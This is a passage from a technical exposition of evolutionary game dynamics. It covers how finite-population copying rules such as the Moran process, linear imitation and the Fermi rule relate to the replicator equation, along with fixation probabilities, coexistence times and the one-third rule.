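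The derivation also extends to mutation. In *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006) allow any number of strategies and let offspring sometimes differ from their parents, which adds mutation terms to the adjusted equation. In one prisoner's dilemma with w = 0.2, its stable rest point is at about 14% cooperators. A population of 10,000 spends most of its time near that share, whereas a population of 50 with the same mutation rate is most often all defectors. The noisy equation becomes unreliable when mutations are much rarer than one per generation in the whole population, because a finite population can then go a long time without one of the strategies.

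### Two populations and the battle of the sexes

A change of speed is harmless when there is only one population, and so only one average fitness. When two populations play against each other, each has its own average fitness. Traulsen and colleagues show the consequences with the "battle of the sexes", Richard Dawkins's model of conflict over parental care. Males are either faithful or philanderers, and females are either coy, insisting on a long courtship, or fast. When most females are fast, philanderers do well. Coy females then do better than fast ones because they avoid being left with the offspring. Once most females are coy, faithful males have the advantage. Once most males are faithful, fast females do better because they skip the long courtship, and philanderers regain the advantage as fast females spread.

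In the simplest version, a philanderer gains 1 with a fast female and loses 1 with a coy one. A faithful male loses 1 with a fast female and gains 1 with a coy one. The female's payoff is always the negative of the male's. Let x be the share of philanderers among males and y the share of fast females among females. The average male payoff is m = (2x − 1)(2y − 1), and the average female payoff is −m.

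Under the replicator equation, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is constant, so the two populations follow a closed orbit around the even split (x = y = 1/2). The adjusted equation divides the male rate of change by 1 − w + wm and the female rate by 1 − w − wm, and no single rescaling of time can remove both divisors.

Suppose w = 0.3, 75% of males are philanderers and 75% of females are fast. Philanderers then have a payoff 1 higher than faithful males, and coy females have a payoff 1 higher than fast ones. If we didn't divide by average fitness, x would rise and y would fall by 0.056 per generation, so the males would move away from an even split as fast as the females moved towards it. Average fitness is 0.775 for males and 0.625 for females, so after the division x rises by 0.073 and y falls by 0.090. The females now approach an even split faster than the males leave it, and the orbit shrinks.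 This happens throughout the cycle, because the sex with the lower average payoff is always the one moving towards an even split. The adjusted equation therefore predicts an inward spiral to stable coexistence, whereas the replicator equation predicts endless cycles.

Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2007), in *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes*, show that the inward pull vanishes to first order at the centre (the even split) and grows only with the cube of the distance from it. Near the centre, noise therefore dominates in any finite population and on average drives the cycle outward.

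Under the linear copying rule, nothing opposes the noise, so every finite population spirals outward on average. Claussen calculates that the average rate is the same as in a population without selection. The closed orbits exist only in the limit of infinite population size. Under the Moran process, the inward pull per update is proportional to w²/N and the outward push to 1/N². The pull is stronger in large populations and the push in small ones, so the average direction reverses at a critical population size.

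Traulsen and colleagues found this reversal in simulations, and Claussen derived that under weak selection it occurs at N_c = 25/w² individuals of each sex. The formula gives 2,500 at w = 0.1 and 278 at w = 0.3, the value in one of the simulations. Selection is no longer weak at w = 0.3, however, and Claussen's fuller expression gives roughly 130. Claussen averages over all states of the two populations with equal weight and notes that other definitions of the average would give other critical sizes.

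Claussen also proves that no such reversal occurs in this game under any pairwise rule, including the Fermi rule, in which the two switching probabilities differ by a smooth function of the payoff difference. A simplified Moran process that compares payoffs with the population average but does not divide by average fitness has no reversal either, so the reversal depends on that division.

Even above the critical size, chance eventually eliminates a strategy in each sex, but coexistence can last a long time. In simulations by Cremer and colleagues with 100 individuals of each sex and w = 0.5, fewer than 0.1% of runs had lost a strategy after 100 generations.

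### Which rules lead to which equation

Maynard Smith asked whether the standard or the adjusted equation describes evolution better. Traulsen and colleagues answer that it depends entirely on how individuals reproduce or copy. Imitation can lead to either equation, so knowing that strategies spread by imitation rather than inheritance is not enough to determine which one applies.

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, consider players who copy out of dissatisfaction. A player reviewing its strategy draws a random aspiration level between a lower and an upper limit, with every value equally likely. If its own payoff falls short, it copies a random member of the population without checking how that member is doing. A player with payoff π is dissatisfied with probability (upper − π)/(upper − lower). The A-players abandon their strategy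 at a rate set by π_A, and new A-players arrive at a rate set by the average payoff π̄. The difference is

x' = x(π_A − π̄)/(upper − lower).

With fixed limits this is the replicator equation. If people's aspirations vary in proportion to the average payoff π̄, the denominator is proportional to π̄, and the result is the adjusted equation for w = 1, up to a constant factor. Benaïm and Weibull point out that players can follow the rule without knowing the game, the population's composition or anyone else's payoff.

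### How close, and for how long

The expansion in powers of 1/N drops small terms without proving that they stay small in total. Benaïm and Weibull supply a bound for a broad class of update processes. For two strategies in one population it reads

Pr(x strays from the equation by ε or more at some time during the period) ≤ 2e^(−ε²cN).

The probability of a given error falls exponentially with population size. The number c depends on the game, the update rule and the length of the period, and it shrinks at least exponentially as the period gets longer. The guarantee therefore covers a fixed stretch of time in a sufficiently large population. (The theorem assumes switching probabilities that do not depend on N. Leaving out games against oneself violates this slightly, by an amount proportional to 1/N that vanishes in the limit.)

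The bound is very conservative. For the donation game over 7.3 generations, the constant in the proof is about 0.00009. With this constant, guaranteeing an error below 5 percentage points with 95% probability would require roughly 16 million players, whereas the small-noise estimate suggests that about 4,000 are enough. The theorem proves that the equation is the correct limit, but simulations give a better estimate of how large the population must be.

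Over longer periods the outcome depends on the rest points. Benaïm and Weibull prove that if the equation's solution approaches a stable rest point, such as 40% contributors in the snowdrift game, a large population very probably does too and stays near it for a time that grows exponentially with N. The population eventually leaves, because under imitation without mutation every finite population ends with a single strategy.

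More recent proofs deal with the Moran process, whose limit depends on how selection strength changes as the population grows. Morandotti and Orlando (2025), in *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process*, prove that it converges to the ordinary replicator equation, for any finite number of strategies, if w goes to zero more slowly than 1/N. This is consistent with the result of Traulsen and colleagues, who hold w fixed, because the divisor 1 − w + wπ̄ in the adjusted equation goes to 1 as w goes to zero, which leaves the ordinary equation. Weaker selection takes longer to act, so one unit of time must contain about N/w updates. With 10,000 players and w = 0.01, that is a million updates, or 100 generations.

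Morandotti and Orlando follow the probability distribution over possible compositions of the population, and measure the distance between two distributions by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. They show that the distance between this distribution and the replicator solution goes to zero at every time in a fixed period. Unlike the derivation by expansion, their proof does not assume that the distribution is smooth.

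Almi, Durastanti and colleagues (2026) extend the method to infinitely many strategies, such as all directions on a circle, and to the other ways w can depend on N in *Scaling Limits for Moran Processes on Metric Strategy Spaces*. Chalub and Souza had earlier worked out which scalings keep the noise and which remove it for two strategies in a fully connected population, in *The continuous limit of the Moran process*.

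| Selection strength as N grows | Updates per unit of time | Limit of the Moran process |
|---|---|---|
| w stays fixed | about N | Adjusted replicator equation |
| w shrinks more slowly than 1/N | about N/w | Replicator equation |
| w shrinks like 1/N | about N² | Replicator equation with random drift |
| w shrinks faster than 1/N | about N² | Random drift alone |

A deterministic equation therefore requires the product wN to be large, and a large N alone does not guarantee this. With a million players and w at one millionth, wN is 1, and chance matters as much as selection.

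### The premises

The derivation of the replicator equation from a complete graph rests on five premises.

1. Everyone plays everyone. The payoffs π_A and π_B then depend only on the number of A-players, wherever those players are.
2. Everyone can copy everyone. An encounter between a focal B-player and an A-playing role model then has probability x(1 − x), and so does the reverse encounter.
3. N is infinite while selection strength stays fixed. The noise and the correction for self-play then vanish but the drift remains. The replicator equation also survives if selection strength shrinks more slowly than 1/N, in a suitably longer unit of time.
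4. Payoffs are averages per game. If players added up their payoffs over N − 1 games, the payoff gap would grow with the population, and a fixed w would mean ever stronger selection. In the Moran process the baseline fitness of 1 − w would then cease to matter.
5. Copying is linear in the payoff difference. More exactly, a B-player's chance of switching to A on meeting an A-player exceeds the reverse chance by a fixed multiple of π_A − π_B. In the Moran process this multiple varies with average fitness, and under the Fermi rule the relation is a curve.

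## The Fermi rule in a well-mixed population

The linear copying rule has a practical drawback. The modeller has to know the largest payoff difference the game allows and divide by it, or the formula can give a copying probability above 1 or below 0. The Fermi rule replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve. The focal player adopts the role model's strategy with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp[−β(π_model − π_focal)]),

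which lies between 0 and 1 for any payoffs and any selection strength β from zero upwards. Suppose β = 1. A player who looks at someone with the same payoff switches half the time. If the role model is ahead by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is ahead by 5, the probability is 99.3%. A player copies someone who is behind by 1 with probability 27%, so mistakes happen, but large mistakes are rare.

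Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the units of the payoffs and the number of games they cover.

### Where the rule comes from

The curve is the Fermi–Dirac distribution from statistical physics, with the payoff difference replacing energy and 1/β replacing temperature. Traulsen and colleagues adopted it for well-mixed populations in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, citing earlier models of players on lattices, two of which are the usual references for the rule.

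The first is the economist Lawrence Blume's *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993). Blume's players reconsider their strategies from time to time. They compare what each option would earn against their current neighbours and usually choose the better one, without copying anyone.

Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, used the curve as a copying rule. Each player plays against its four neighbours and itself and adds up the payoffs. A random player then picks one random neighbour and copies its strategy with the probability above. Szabó and Tőke write 1/K for β and describe K as noise that permits irrational choices. Their K values of 0.1 and 0.5 correspond to β = 10 and β = 2. They were modifying a model by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which everyone adopts the strategy of the best-scoring player nearby, partly because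 the smoother rule suited the approximation methods they wanted to use.

Blume's players can adopt a strategy that nobody currently uses, while copying can never bring back a lost one. The difference also matters when players may have different payoff functions. For well-mixed populations of such players, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) prove in *The Cooperation Ceiling* an upper bound on the probability of cooperation under any rule that works only by comparing different players' payoffs, including the Moran process and Fermi copying. Players who instead weigh their own alternatives, as Blume's do, can exceed that bound. The rest of this section concerns copying among identical players.

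### From the copying rule to an equation

The derivation follows the same steps as for the linear rule, with the new copying probability. Write z for β(π_A − π_B). Then

T+ = x(1 − x)/(1 + e^(−z)) and T− = x(1 − x)/(1 + e^z).

The first fraction equals x(1 − x)e^z/(e^z + 1), so subtracting the second from it leaves x(1 − x)(e^z − 1)/(e^z + 1). The last factor is the hyperbolic tangent of z/2, and as N goes to infinity the result is

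x' = x(1 − x) tanh[β(π_A − π_B)/2].

tanh is zero at zero, rises almost linearly at first, and levels off at 1 for large positive arguments and −1 for large negative ones. The sum T+ + T− is again x(1 − x), so in a finite population the noise is the same as under the linear rule. The ratio T−/T+ is e^(−z), which makes the chance that one strategy takes over a finite population unusually easy to calculate.

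With two strategies, this equation and the replicator equation differ only in speed. Since tanh has the same sign as its argument, x rises when A-players earn more and falls when they earn less. The rest points are the same because tanh is zero only at zero. For any β, the snowdrift game still settles at 40% contributors, and stag hunters still need a share above 75% to spread.

For small β, tanh(z/2) is close to z/2, and the equation is approximately the replicator equation multiplied by β/2. In the previous section's donation game, linear copying multiplied the replicator equation by 0.6, which corresponds to β = 1.2. Defectors took 7.3 generations to grow from 10% to 50% of the population under linear copying, and they take 7.5 under the Fermi rule. The following figures are for the same game (c = 0.5, payoffs averaged per game) at other values of β.

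| Donation game, c = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the defector-to-cooperator ratio, tanh equation | 0.025 | 0.245 | 0.987 |
| Growth rate of the same ratio, replicator equation times β/2 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Generations from 10% to 50% defectors, tanh equation | 88 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Generations from 10% to 50% defectors, replicator equation times β/2 | 88 | 8.8 | 0.9 |

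No rule of this kind can reach a rate of 2.5. Each player reconsiders once per generation on average, so even if every cooperator who looks at a defector switches, and no defector ever switches to cooperation, the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows at rate 1. The tanh equation has the same limit, because tanh never exceeds 1. A straight line with the Fermi curve's slope at zero would require cooperators to copy defectors with probability 1.75 at β = 10.

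In the donation game the payoff difference is the same at every x, so the tanh equation is exactly a replicator equation in a different unit of time. In other games the slowdown varies with x. In Sigmund's snowdrift game, with payoffs in dollars and β = 1, contributors earn 10 − 25x more than non-contributors. At 20% contributors the difference is 5 dollars, and the population moves at 39% of the speed given by the replicator equation times β/2. At 38% contributors the difference is 50 cents, and the two speeds differ by 2%. The population therefore starts more slowly under the Fermi rule but approaches the 40% equilibrium at the same final rate.

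As β goes to infinity, tanh becomes a step from −1 to 1. Every encounter between unequal players then ends with the worse-off one copying the better-off one, and

x' = x(1 − x) if A earns more, and x' = −x(1 − x) if B earns more.

Traulsen and Hauert call the resulting dynamics "imitate the better". Only the order of the payoffs matters in this limit, so a small payoff advantage has the same effect as a large one.

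The agreement at small β holds for any smooth rule, because the equation depends on the difference between the chances of copying in the two directions, and that difference is nearly proportional to the payoff gap when selection is weak. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) excludes rules under which nobody ever copies a player who earns less, because such a population always moves in the direction of selection, however weak selection is. In an infinite population, even a rule of that type can produce the replicator equation. Under the rule in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, players copy only those who did better, with a probability proportional to the payoff gap, so the difference between the two directions is also proportional to the gap.

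### Three or more strategies

With two strategies, everyone who considers switching compares the same two payoffs. With more strategies there are several comparisons, and the curve weights them unequally. Each pair of strategies i and j contributes its own tanh term, so

x_i' = x_i Σ_j x_j tanh[β(π_i − π_j)/2].

If tanh were linear, the sum would depend only on π_i − π̄, the average of π_i − π_j over the whole population, and the result would be the replicator equation. Because tanh flattens as its argument grows, large payoff gaps contribute less than proportionally, and a strategy's growth depends on how the other strategies' payoffs are spread around its own.

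Rock-paper-scissors shows the effect. Let a win add 1 to payoff and a loss subtract 1, and suppose that 10% of players use rock, 50% paper and 40% scissors. The average payoffs are then −0.1 for rock, −0.3 for paper and 0.4 for scissors, and the population average is 0. Rock earns less than average, so its share falls under the replicator equation. Under the Fermi rule, the growth rate of rock is

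0.5 tanh(0.1β) − 0.4 tanh(0.25β).

At β = 1 this is −0.048, close to the −0.05 from the replicator equation multiplied by β/2. At β = 20 it is +0.082, so rock spreads. Rock players earn more than paper players, who make up half the population, and less than scissors players, who make up 40%. The payoff gap between rock and scissors is more than twice the gap between rock and paper, but once β is above about 10.8 the greater number of paper players outweighs this difference.

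The Fermi rule has the same rest points as the replicator equation. Among the strategies present, the one with the highest payoff keeps growing as long as any other earns less, so the population is at rest only when all of them earn the same. Small deviations from a rest point that includes every strategy also behave the same way under both equations, because the payoff gaps are then small and tanh is nearly linear near zero. The two equations differ in the paths that populations take between rest points.

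In a symmetric game that difference may not affect the final outcome. *q-deformed evolutionary dynamics in simple matrix games* (Kitching and Galla, 2024) studies rock-paper-scissors games in which every win brings the same payoff and every loss the same penalty. With ordinary Fermi copying, the population spirals inward, follows closed orbits or spirals outward under the same conditions as in the replicator equation.

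The outcome can change when the wins are unequal. Suppose rock gains 4 from beating scissors, the other two winners gain 1 each, and every loser gets −1.5. When almost everyone plays one strategy, the strategy that beats it grows from rarity at a rate set by its payoff for winning, and the third strategy declines at a rate set by its payoff for losing. A population near the edge, with one strategy always close to extinction, moves back toward the middle if the product of the three growth rates is larger than the product of the three rates of decline.

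| | Product of recovery rates | Product of rates of decline | Near the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.4 | Moves inward |
| Fermi rule, β = 2 | 1.00 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58 | 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.74 | Moves outward |

Under the replicator equation, every population that starts with all three strategies ends at about 31% rock, 49% paper and 19% scissors. Under the Fermi rule with β = 2, a population that starts close to this mixture still spirals into it, but one that starts near the edge cycles ever closer to losing a strategy. This happens because the Fermi function reduces the effect of the one large win much more than that of the moderate losses. The cycling toward the edge first appears at β ≈ 0.49, which is not extreme selection for these payoffs.

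Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, study a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with mutation between three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat carries a cost. The game has a rest point with all three strategies present, which is stable only if mutation is frequent enough. At any given cost, the required mutation rate is highest under the Fermi rule, lower under linear pairwise copying, and lowest under the Moran process, although the general picture is similar for all the rules. Payoffs in this game run up to 50 per match, so many comparisons fall on the flat part of the Fermi curve.

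*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2013) shows that under pairwise comparison in a finite population, the ranking of the strategies can change with the strength of selection, β. A result derived for small β therefore needs checking before being used at large β.

### Payoffs added up over all games

So far π_A and π_B have been average payoffs per game, but many models use total payoffs. On a complete graph, the total is N − 1 times the average. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* (2014) points out that multiplying payoffs is identical to changing the selection strength, so using totals with strength β is the same as using averages with strength β(N − 1).

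The table shows how much this strengthens selection as the population grows, for the donation game with b = 1, c = 0.5 and a fixed β of 0.01.

| Players | Defector's lead per game | Defector's lead in total | Growth rate with averages | Growth rate with totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.553 | 10.5 | 0.0028 | 0.052 |
| 200 | 0.505 | 100.5 | 0.0025 | 0.46 |
| 2,000 | 0.5005 | 1,000.5 | 0.0025 | 1.00 |

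With average payoffs, the growth rate of the defector-to-cooperator ratio barely changes between 20 and 2,000 players. With total payoffs, selection is weak among 20 players, but 2,000 players practically always copy whoever does better. If N goes to infinity at fixed β, total payoffs lead to the step function, so β must shrink at least as fast as 1/N to recover the replicator equation.

Published values of β are hard to compare for this reason. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, Traulsen and colleagues use total payoffs in a population of 20, so their β of 0.1 is equivalent to 1.9 with payoffs per game. In their prisoner's dilemma (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 2), a defector's total payoff is 21 higher than a cooperator's. A cooperator who compares payoffs with a defector therefore switches with probability 89% at β = 0.1 and 55% at β = 0.01.

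*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports simulations of repeated games with Fermi copying, in which each player picks m partners at random and adds up its payoffs without dividing by the number of games. Raising m from 1 to 100 hardly changed the outcome. This is consistent with the paper's finding that the simulated populations reached high payoffs over a broad range of β, because adding up more games acts much like raising β. In a model whose outcome depends on β, m should matter.

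### Payoffs from a single game

At the other extreme, players may compare the results of one game each. Under linear copying, this makes no difference in an infinite population because chance differences in opponents average out. *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (Nicole, Sollich and Galla, 2017) describes a version in which the two players being compared each play once against the same third player. This version also gives the replicator equation.

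A curved rule lacks this property, as *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* notes for the Fermi function, and the rest point can also move. In a snowdrift game with T = 6, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, cooperators earn 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x on average and defectors earn 6x + (1 − x) = 1 + 5x. These payoffs are equal at x = 1/4, so with averaged payoffs the population settles at 25% cooperators for every β.

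Now let each player play one game against a random opponent. A cooperator has either 3 or 2, and a defector has either 6 or 1. If β is very large, whoever has more wins the comparison for certain. The cooperator wins if the defector met another defector, which happens with probability 1 − x, and loses if the defector met a cooperator, which happens with probability x. Hence

x' = x(1 − x)[(1 − x) − x] = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x),

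and the population settles at 50% cooperators. At that point defectors earn 3.5 on average and cooperators only 2.5, yet defectors do not spread. They owe their higher average to occasional large wins, and a win by 4 persuades an observer no more than a win by 1 does when β is very large.

| Selection strength β | Cooperators, averaged payoffs | Cooperators, single-game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 25% |
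| 1 | 25% | 38% |
| 3 | 25% | 49% |
| Very large | 25% | 50% |

In the donation game, using single-game payoffs instead of averaged payoffs slows the spread of defection but doesn't reverse it. A cooperator can earn more than a defector if the cooperator met a cooperator and the defector met a defector, but the defector's advantages in the other cases outweigh this for any β. When β is very large and there are equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows half as fast as it does with averaged payoffs.

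Other nonlinear rules are also sensitive to the number of games, and this may hurt cooperators. In *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2006), s random pairs play a game, one player reproduces with probability proportional to its payoff, and all payoffs then return to zero. The population has 100 members, and in the snowdrift game cooperators and defectors should coexist at about 19% cooperators. The population stays near that share for a long time when s = 100, but moves toward all defectors when s = 5. A stag hunt whose threshold should be at 49% ends with everyone hunting hare when s = 1. Giving every player some background fitness that does not depend on the game reduces the shift, but it remains noticeable even when the background contributes about as much as the game does.

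### Requiring several role models to agree

All of these models have the focal player look at one other person. People often want more confirmation before they change their behaviour, and Kitching and Galla build this into the Fermi rule. The focal player draws q members of the population at random, possibly the same one more than once. It considers switching only if all q use the other strategy, and it then switches with the Fermi probability for the difference in average payoffs. A B-player sees q A-players in a row with probability x^q, so in an infinite population on a complete graph

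x' = (1 − x)x^q/(1 + e^(−z)) − x(1 − x)^q/(1 + e^z), with z = β(π_A − π_B) as before.

For q = 1 this is the tanh equation. For larger q, strategy frequencies change even when payoffs have no influence. With β = 0 and q = 2, x' is x(1 − x)(2x − 1)/2, so the majority strategy spreads. The agreement requirement disadvantages rare strategies most, because a player seldom draws two users of a rare strategy in succession.

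Kitching and Galla study one game at increasing values of q. With β absorbed into the payoffs, the advantage of A over B is 4 − 7x, so the game is of the snowdrift type, with a stable mixture at x = 4/7. Setting x' to zero in their equation gives the rest points for integer values of q.

| Role models who must agree | Rest points between 0 and 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 57% (stable) | Always ends at 57% A |
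| q = 2 | 2% (unstable), 68% (stable), 92% (unstable) | Below 2% A dies out, above 92% A takes over, otherwise 68% |
| q = 3 | 24% (unstable) | Below 24% A dies out, above it A takes over |

When q exceeds 1, two new unstable rest points appear, one at each end. As q rises, the stable mixture and the upper unstable point approach each other, and at q of about 2.15 they meet and vanish. (The formula is defined for fractional q, although a fractional number of people cannot be drawn.) Beyond that value the game has the same flow as a stag hunt, with two stable ends and a threshold between them, even though the payoffs have not changed.

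In the donation game with q = 2, the equation has a threshold at a cooperator share of 1/(1 + e^(−βc)). For c = 0.5 and β = 1 this is 62%, so a population that starts with 70% cooperators ends with only cooperators, even though defectors earn more throughout. Stronger selection raises the threshold, which reaches 99.3% at β = 10.

*Social learning with complex contagion* (2024) presents a related model that reduces to the ordinary replicator equation when one of its parameters equals 1. When that parameter is greater than 1, a population playing rock-paper-scissors ends with a single strategy instead of cycling.

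The fraction x therefore need not follow the replicator equation or have the same rest points, even in an infinite, completely connected population with averaged payoffs. Whether it does also depends on how many people a player consults before switching.

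## What a finite complete graph does that the equation does not show

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share of a mixed population can approach zero but never reach it. On a complete graph with N players, all but one strategy eventually disappear, unless mutation brings them back. With two strategies, fewer than N updates in the same direction can turn any mixture into a population with only one strategy, which then stays as it is. Under the Fermi rule, such a run always has positive probability, so it eventually happens with probability one. Biologists say that the surviving strategy has reached fixation.

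### The fixation probability

Let φ_j be the probability that A takes over a population that now has j A-players. The next update raises j by one with probability T+, lowers it by one with probability T−, and otherwise changes nothing. Therefore

φ_j = T+ φ_{j+1} + T− φ_{j−1} + (1 − T+ − T−) φ_j,

which rearranges to

φ_{j+1} − φ_j = γ_j (φ_j − φ_{j−1}), with γ_j = T−/T+.

Each additional A-player improves A's chances by γ_j times as much as the previous one did. The improvements start at φ_1, because φ_0 = 0, and they must add up to 1, because φ_N = 1. Traulsen and Hauert obtain from this

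φ_1 = 1/(1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1}).

Updates that leave the population unchanged do not affect fixation probabilities, so two rules with the same ratio γ = T−/T+ in every state give the same probabilities, even if one reaches fixation much faster. If payoffs have no influence, every γ is 1 and a single mutant takes over with probability 1/N.

Under the Fermi rule, γ_j is e^(−βD_j), where D_j is A's payoff lead over B (negative if A is behind) when there are j A-players. Multiplying these ratios adds up the leads. With L_i = D_1 + … + D_i and L_0 = 0,

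φ_k = (sum of e^(−βL_i) for i from 0 to k − 1) / (the same sum for i from 0 to N − 1).

If the lead has the same value D in every state, as in the donation game, both sums are geometric series and

φ_k = (1 − e^(−βDk))/(1 − e^(−βDN)).

Suppose each of 20 people plays a prisoner's dilemma with the other 19 and adds up the payoffs, with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2. When there are j cooperators, a cooperator earns 3(j − 1) + (20 − j) = 2j + 17 and a defector earns 4j + 2(19 − j) = 2j + 38. A cooperator therefore earns 21 less than a defector whatever the value of j, so D = −21, and βD = −0.21 at β = 0.01. A single cooperator takes over the population with probability (e^0.21 − 1)/(e^4.2 − 1), which is 0.234/65.7, or 0.0036.

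| Cooperators at the start, out of 20 | No selection | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.36% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10 | 50% | 10.9% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 19 | 95% | 81% | 12% |

The replicator equation predicts that defection wins from all of these starting points. At β = 0.01, a lone defector among 19 cooperators earns more than anyone else but still disappears 81% of the time, and cooperators who start as half the population take over about one time in nine. At β = 0.1, defection is nearly certain to win, as the equation predicts, unless there is only one defector at the start.

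In other games the lead changes with j, and the sums have no exact short form. Traulsen and colleagues replace them with integrals, which gives a formula using the error function (the area under a bell curve). The formula matched their simulations closely with only 20 players. In a stag hunt with R = 4, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2, the threshold for 20 players is 11 stag hunters. At β = 0.1, stag hunters take over with probability 0.3% if they start with five players and 96% if they start with fifteen, so the probability rises steeply with the starting number instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at the threshold, as it does in the equation.

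### How long coexistence lasts

A finite population departs furthest from the equation in the snowdrift game, where the equation predicts permanent coexistence but one strategy eventually dies out. *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak, 2007) calculates how long this takes in a population of 20 when b = 1, c = 0.5 and payoffs add up over all games. Starting from one cooperator, the average is of the order of 10^9 updates at β = 1, where the paper's formula gives about 6 × 10^9, or 300 million generations. The paper also reports 10^42 updates at β = 3, which looks like a slip, since the formula gives about 2 × 10^26 there and reaches 10^42 only at β = 5.

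The payoff differences between the two strategies explain these numbers. The strategies earn the same when there are between 12 and 13 cooperators, and the population quickly reaches that region and fluctuates around it. To end in full cooperation, it has to go from 13 cooperators to 20 even though defectors earn more at every step. Defectors earn 0.5 more when there are 13 cooperators, 1.25 more when there are 14, and so on up to 5 more when there are 19. These differences add up to 19.25, and the wait grows roughly as e^(19.25β). On the way down to full defection, cooperators earn more, and the differences add up to 52.5. Under strong selection, the population therefore almost always ends in full cooperation, after a wait longer than a human lifetime.

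A larger population must take more steps against selection. If payoffs are averages per game, the payoff differences over those steps add up to roughly N/24 in this game, so at β = 1 every 24 extra players multiply the wait by about 2.7.

*Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (Assaf and Mobilia, 2010) treats coexistence as a metastable state, which lasts a long time until a rare large fluctuation ends it. The probability that coexistence survives to time t falls as e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time until it ends, so an individual population may lose a strategy long before or long after τ. Assaf and Mobilia also show that the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes the noise well near the rest point, becomes unreliable for these rare events unless selection is weak. In the example above, the Fokker–Planck equation replaces each term βD with 2 tanh(βD/2), which levels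 off at 2. At β = 1 this gives an exponent of 10.7 instead of 19.25, and the predicted average time is several thousand times too short.

Other games have no such trap. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) proves for a related imitation process on complete graphs that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt settle quickly, whereas the snowdrift game remains mixed for an exponentially long time. Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, measure speed relative to neutral drift. Under the Moran process without selection, a mutant that takes over needs N(N − 1) updates on average, which is 19 generations for 20 players. They also prove that in any one game, a single A-player and a single B-player need the same average time to take over when they succeed. In the prisoner's dilemma above, at β = 0.01, a lone defector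 succeeds 54 times as often as a lone cooperator, but successful cooperators take the same time on average.

### The one-third rule

In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) say that selection favours A replacing B if the fixation probability of a single A-player, φ_1, is greater than 1/N, the value for a neutral mutant. Under the Fermi rule, this holds exactly when the average of e^(−βL_i), over i from 0 to N − 1, is less than 1.

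If β is very small, e^(−βL_i) is close to 1 − βL_i, and the condition is that the average of the running totals L_i is positive. The lead D_1 is part of every total except L_0, while D_{N−1} is part of only one. In general D_j counts N − j times, so the leads that matter most are those when A is still rare. The average share of A under these weights is one-third in a large population. Because A's lead changes linearly with its share, the weighted average of the lead equals the lead at x = 1/3. Selection therefore favours A if

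(R − T)/3 + 2(S − P)/3 > 0, or R + 2S > T + 2P.

In a coordination game such as the stag hunt, A earns more than B above the threshold x* and less below it, so the condition becomes x* < 1/3, which is called the one-third rule. The Moran process gives the same rule because its ratio T−/T+ is also close to 1 − w(π_A − π_B) when w is small.

Nowak and colleagues apply it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1) between tit-for-tat and always defect. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, the defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. Tit-for-tat does better once its share exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. A single tit-for-tat player in a large population is far below that, so under the replicator equation it dies out. The threshold is also far below one-third, however, so under weak selection a single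 tit-for-tat player is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant would be. The exact condition for N players,

R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) > T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4)

(with the ten-round payoffs in place of R, S, T and P), holds here in any population of four or more.

Selection opposes the tit-for-tat player's initial spread but still favours its takeover, because the gains after the threshold outweigh the losses before it. For this reason, Nowak and colleagues call B evolutionarily stable in a population of size N only if selection opposes both a single A-player's invasion and its takeover. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* constructs snowdrift games with more than two players in which selection also opposes invasion but favours takeover.

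A different comparison asks which of the two takeovers is more likely. Let ρ_A be the probability that one A-player takes over a population of B-players, and ρ_B the reverse. Their ratio is the product of all the γ's:

ρ_B/ρ_A = e^(−βL_{N−1}).

Here the payoff difference between A and B counts equally at every possible number of A players. The average share of A is therefore one-half, so in a large population ρ_A is greater than ρ_B if R + S > T + P. In a coordination game, this condition means that x* < 1/2 and A is the risk-dominant strategy. Under the Fermi rule, the condition is the same at any selection strength. If mutations are rare, the population spends most of its time in a uniform state, and the ratio ρ_A/ρ_B determines how that time divides between all-A and all-B.

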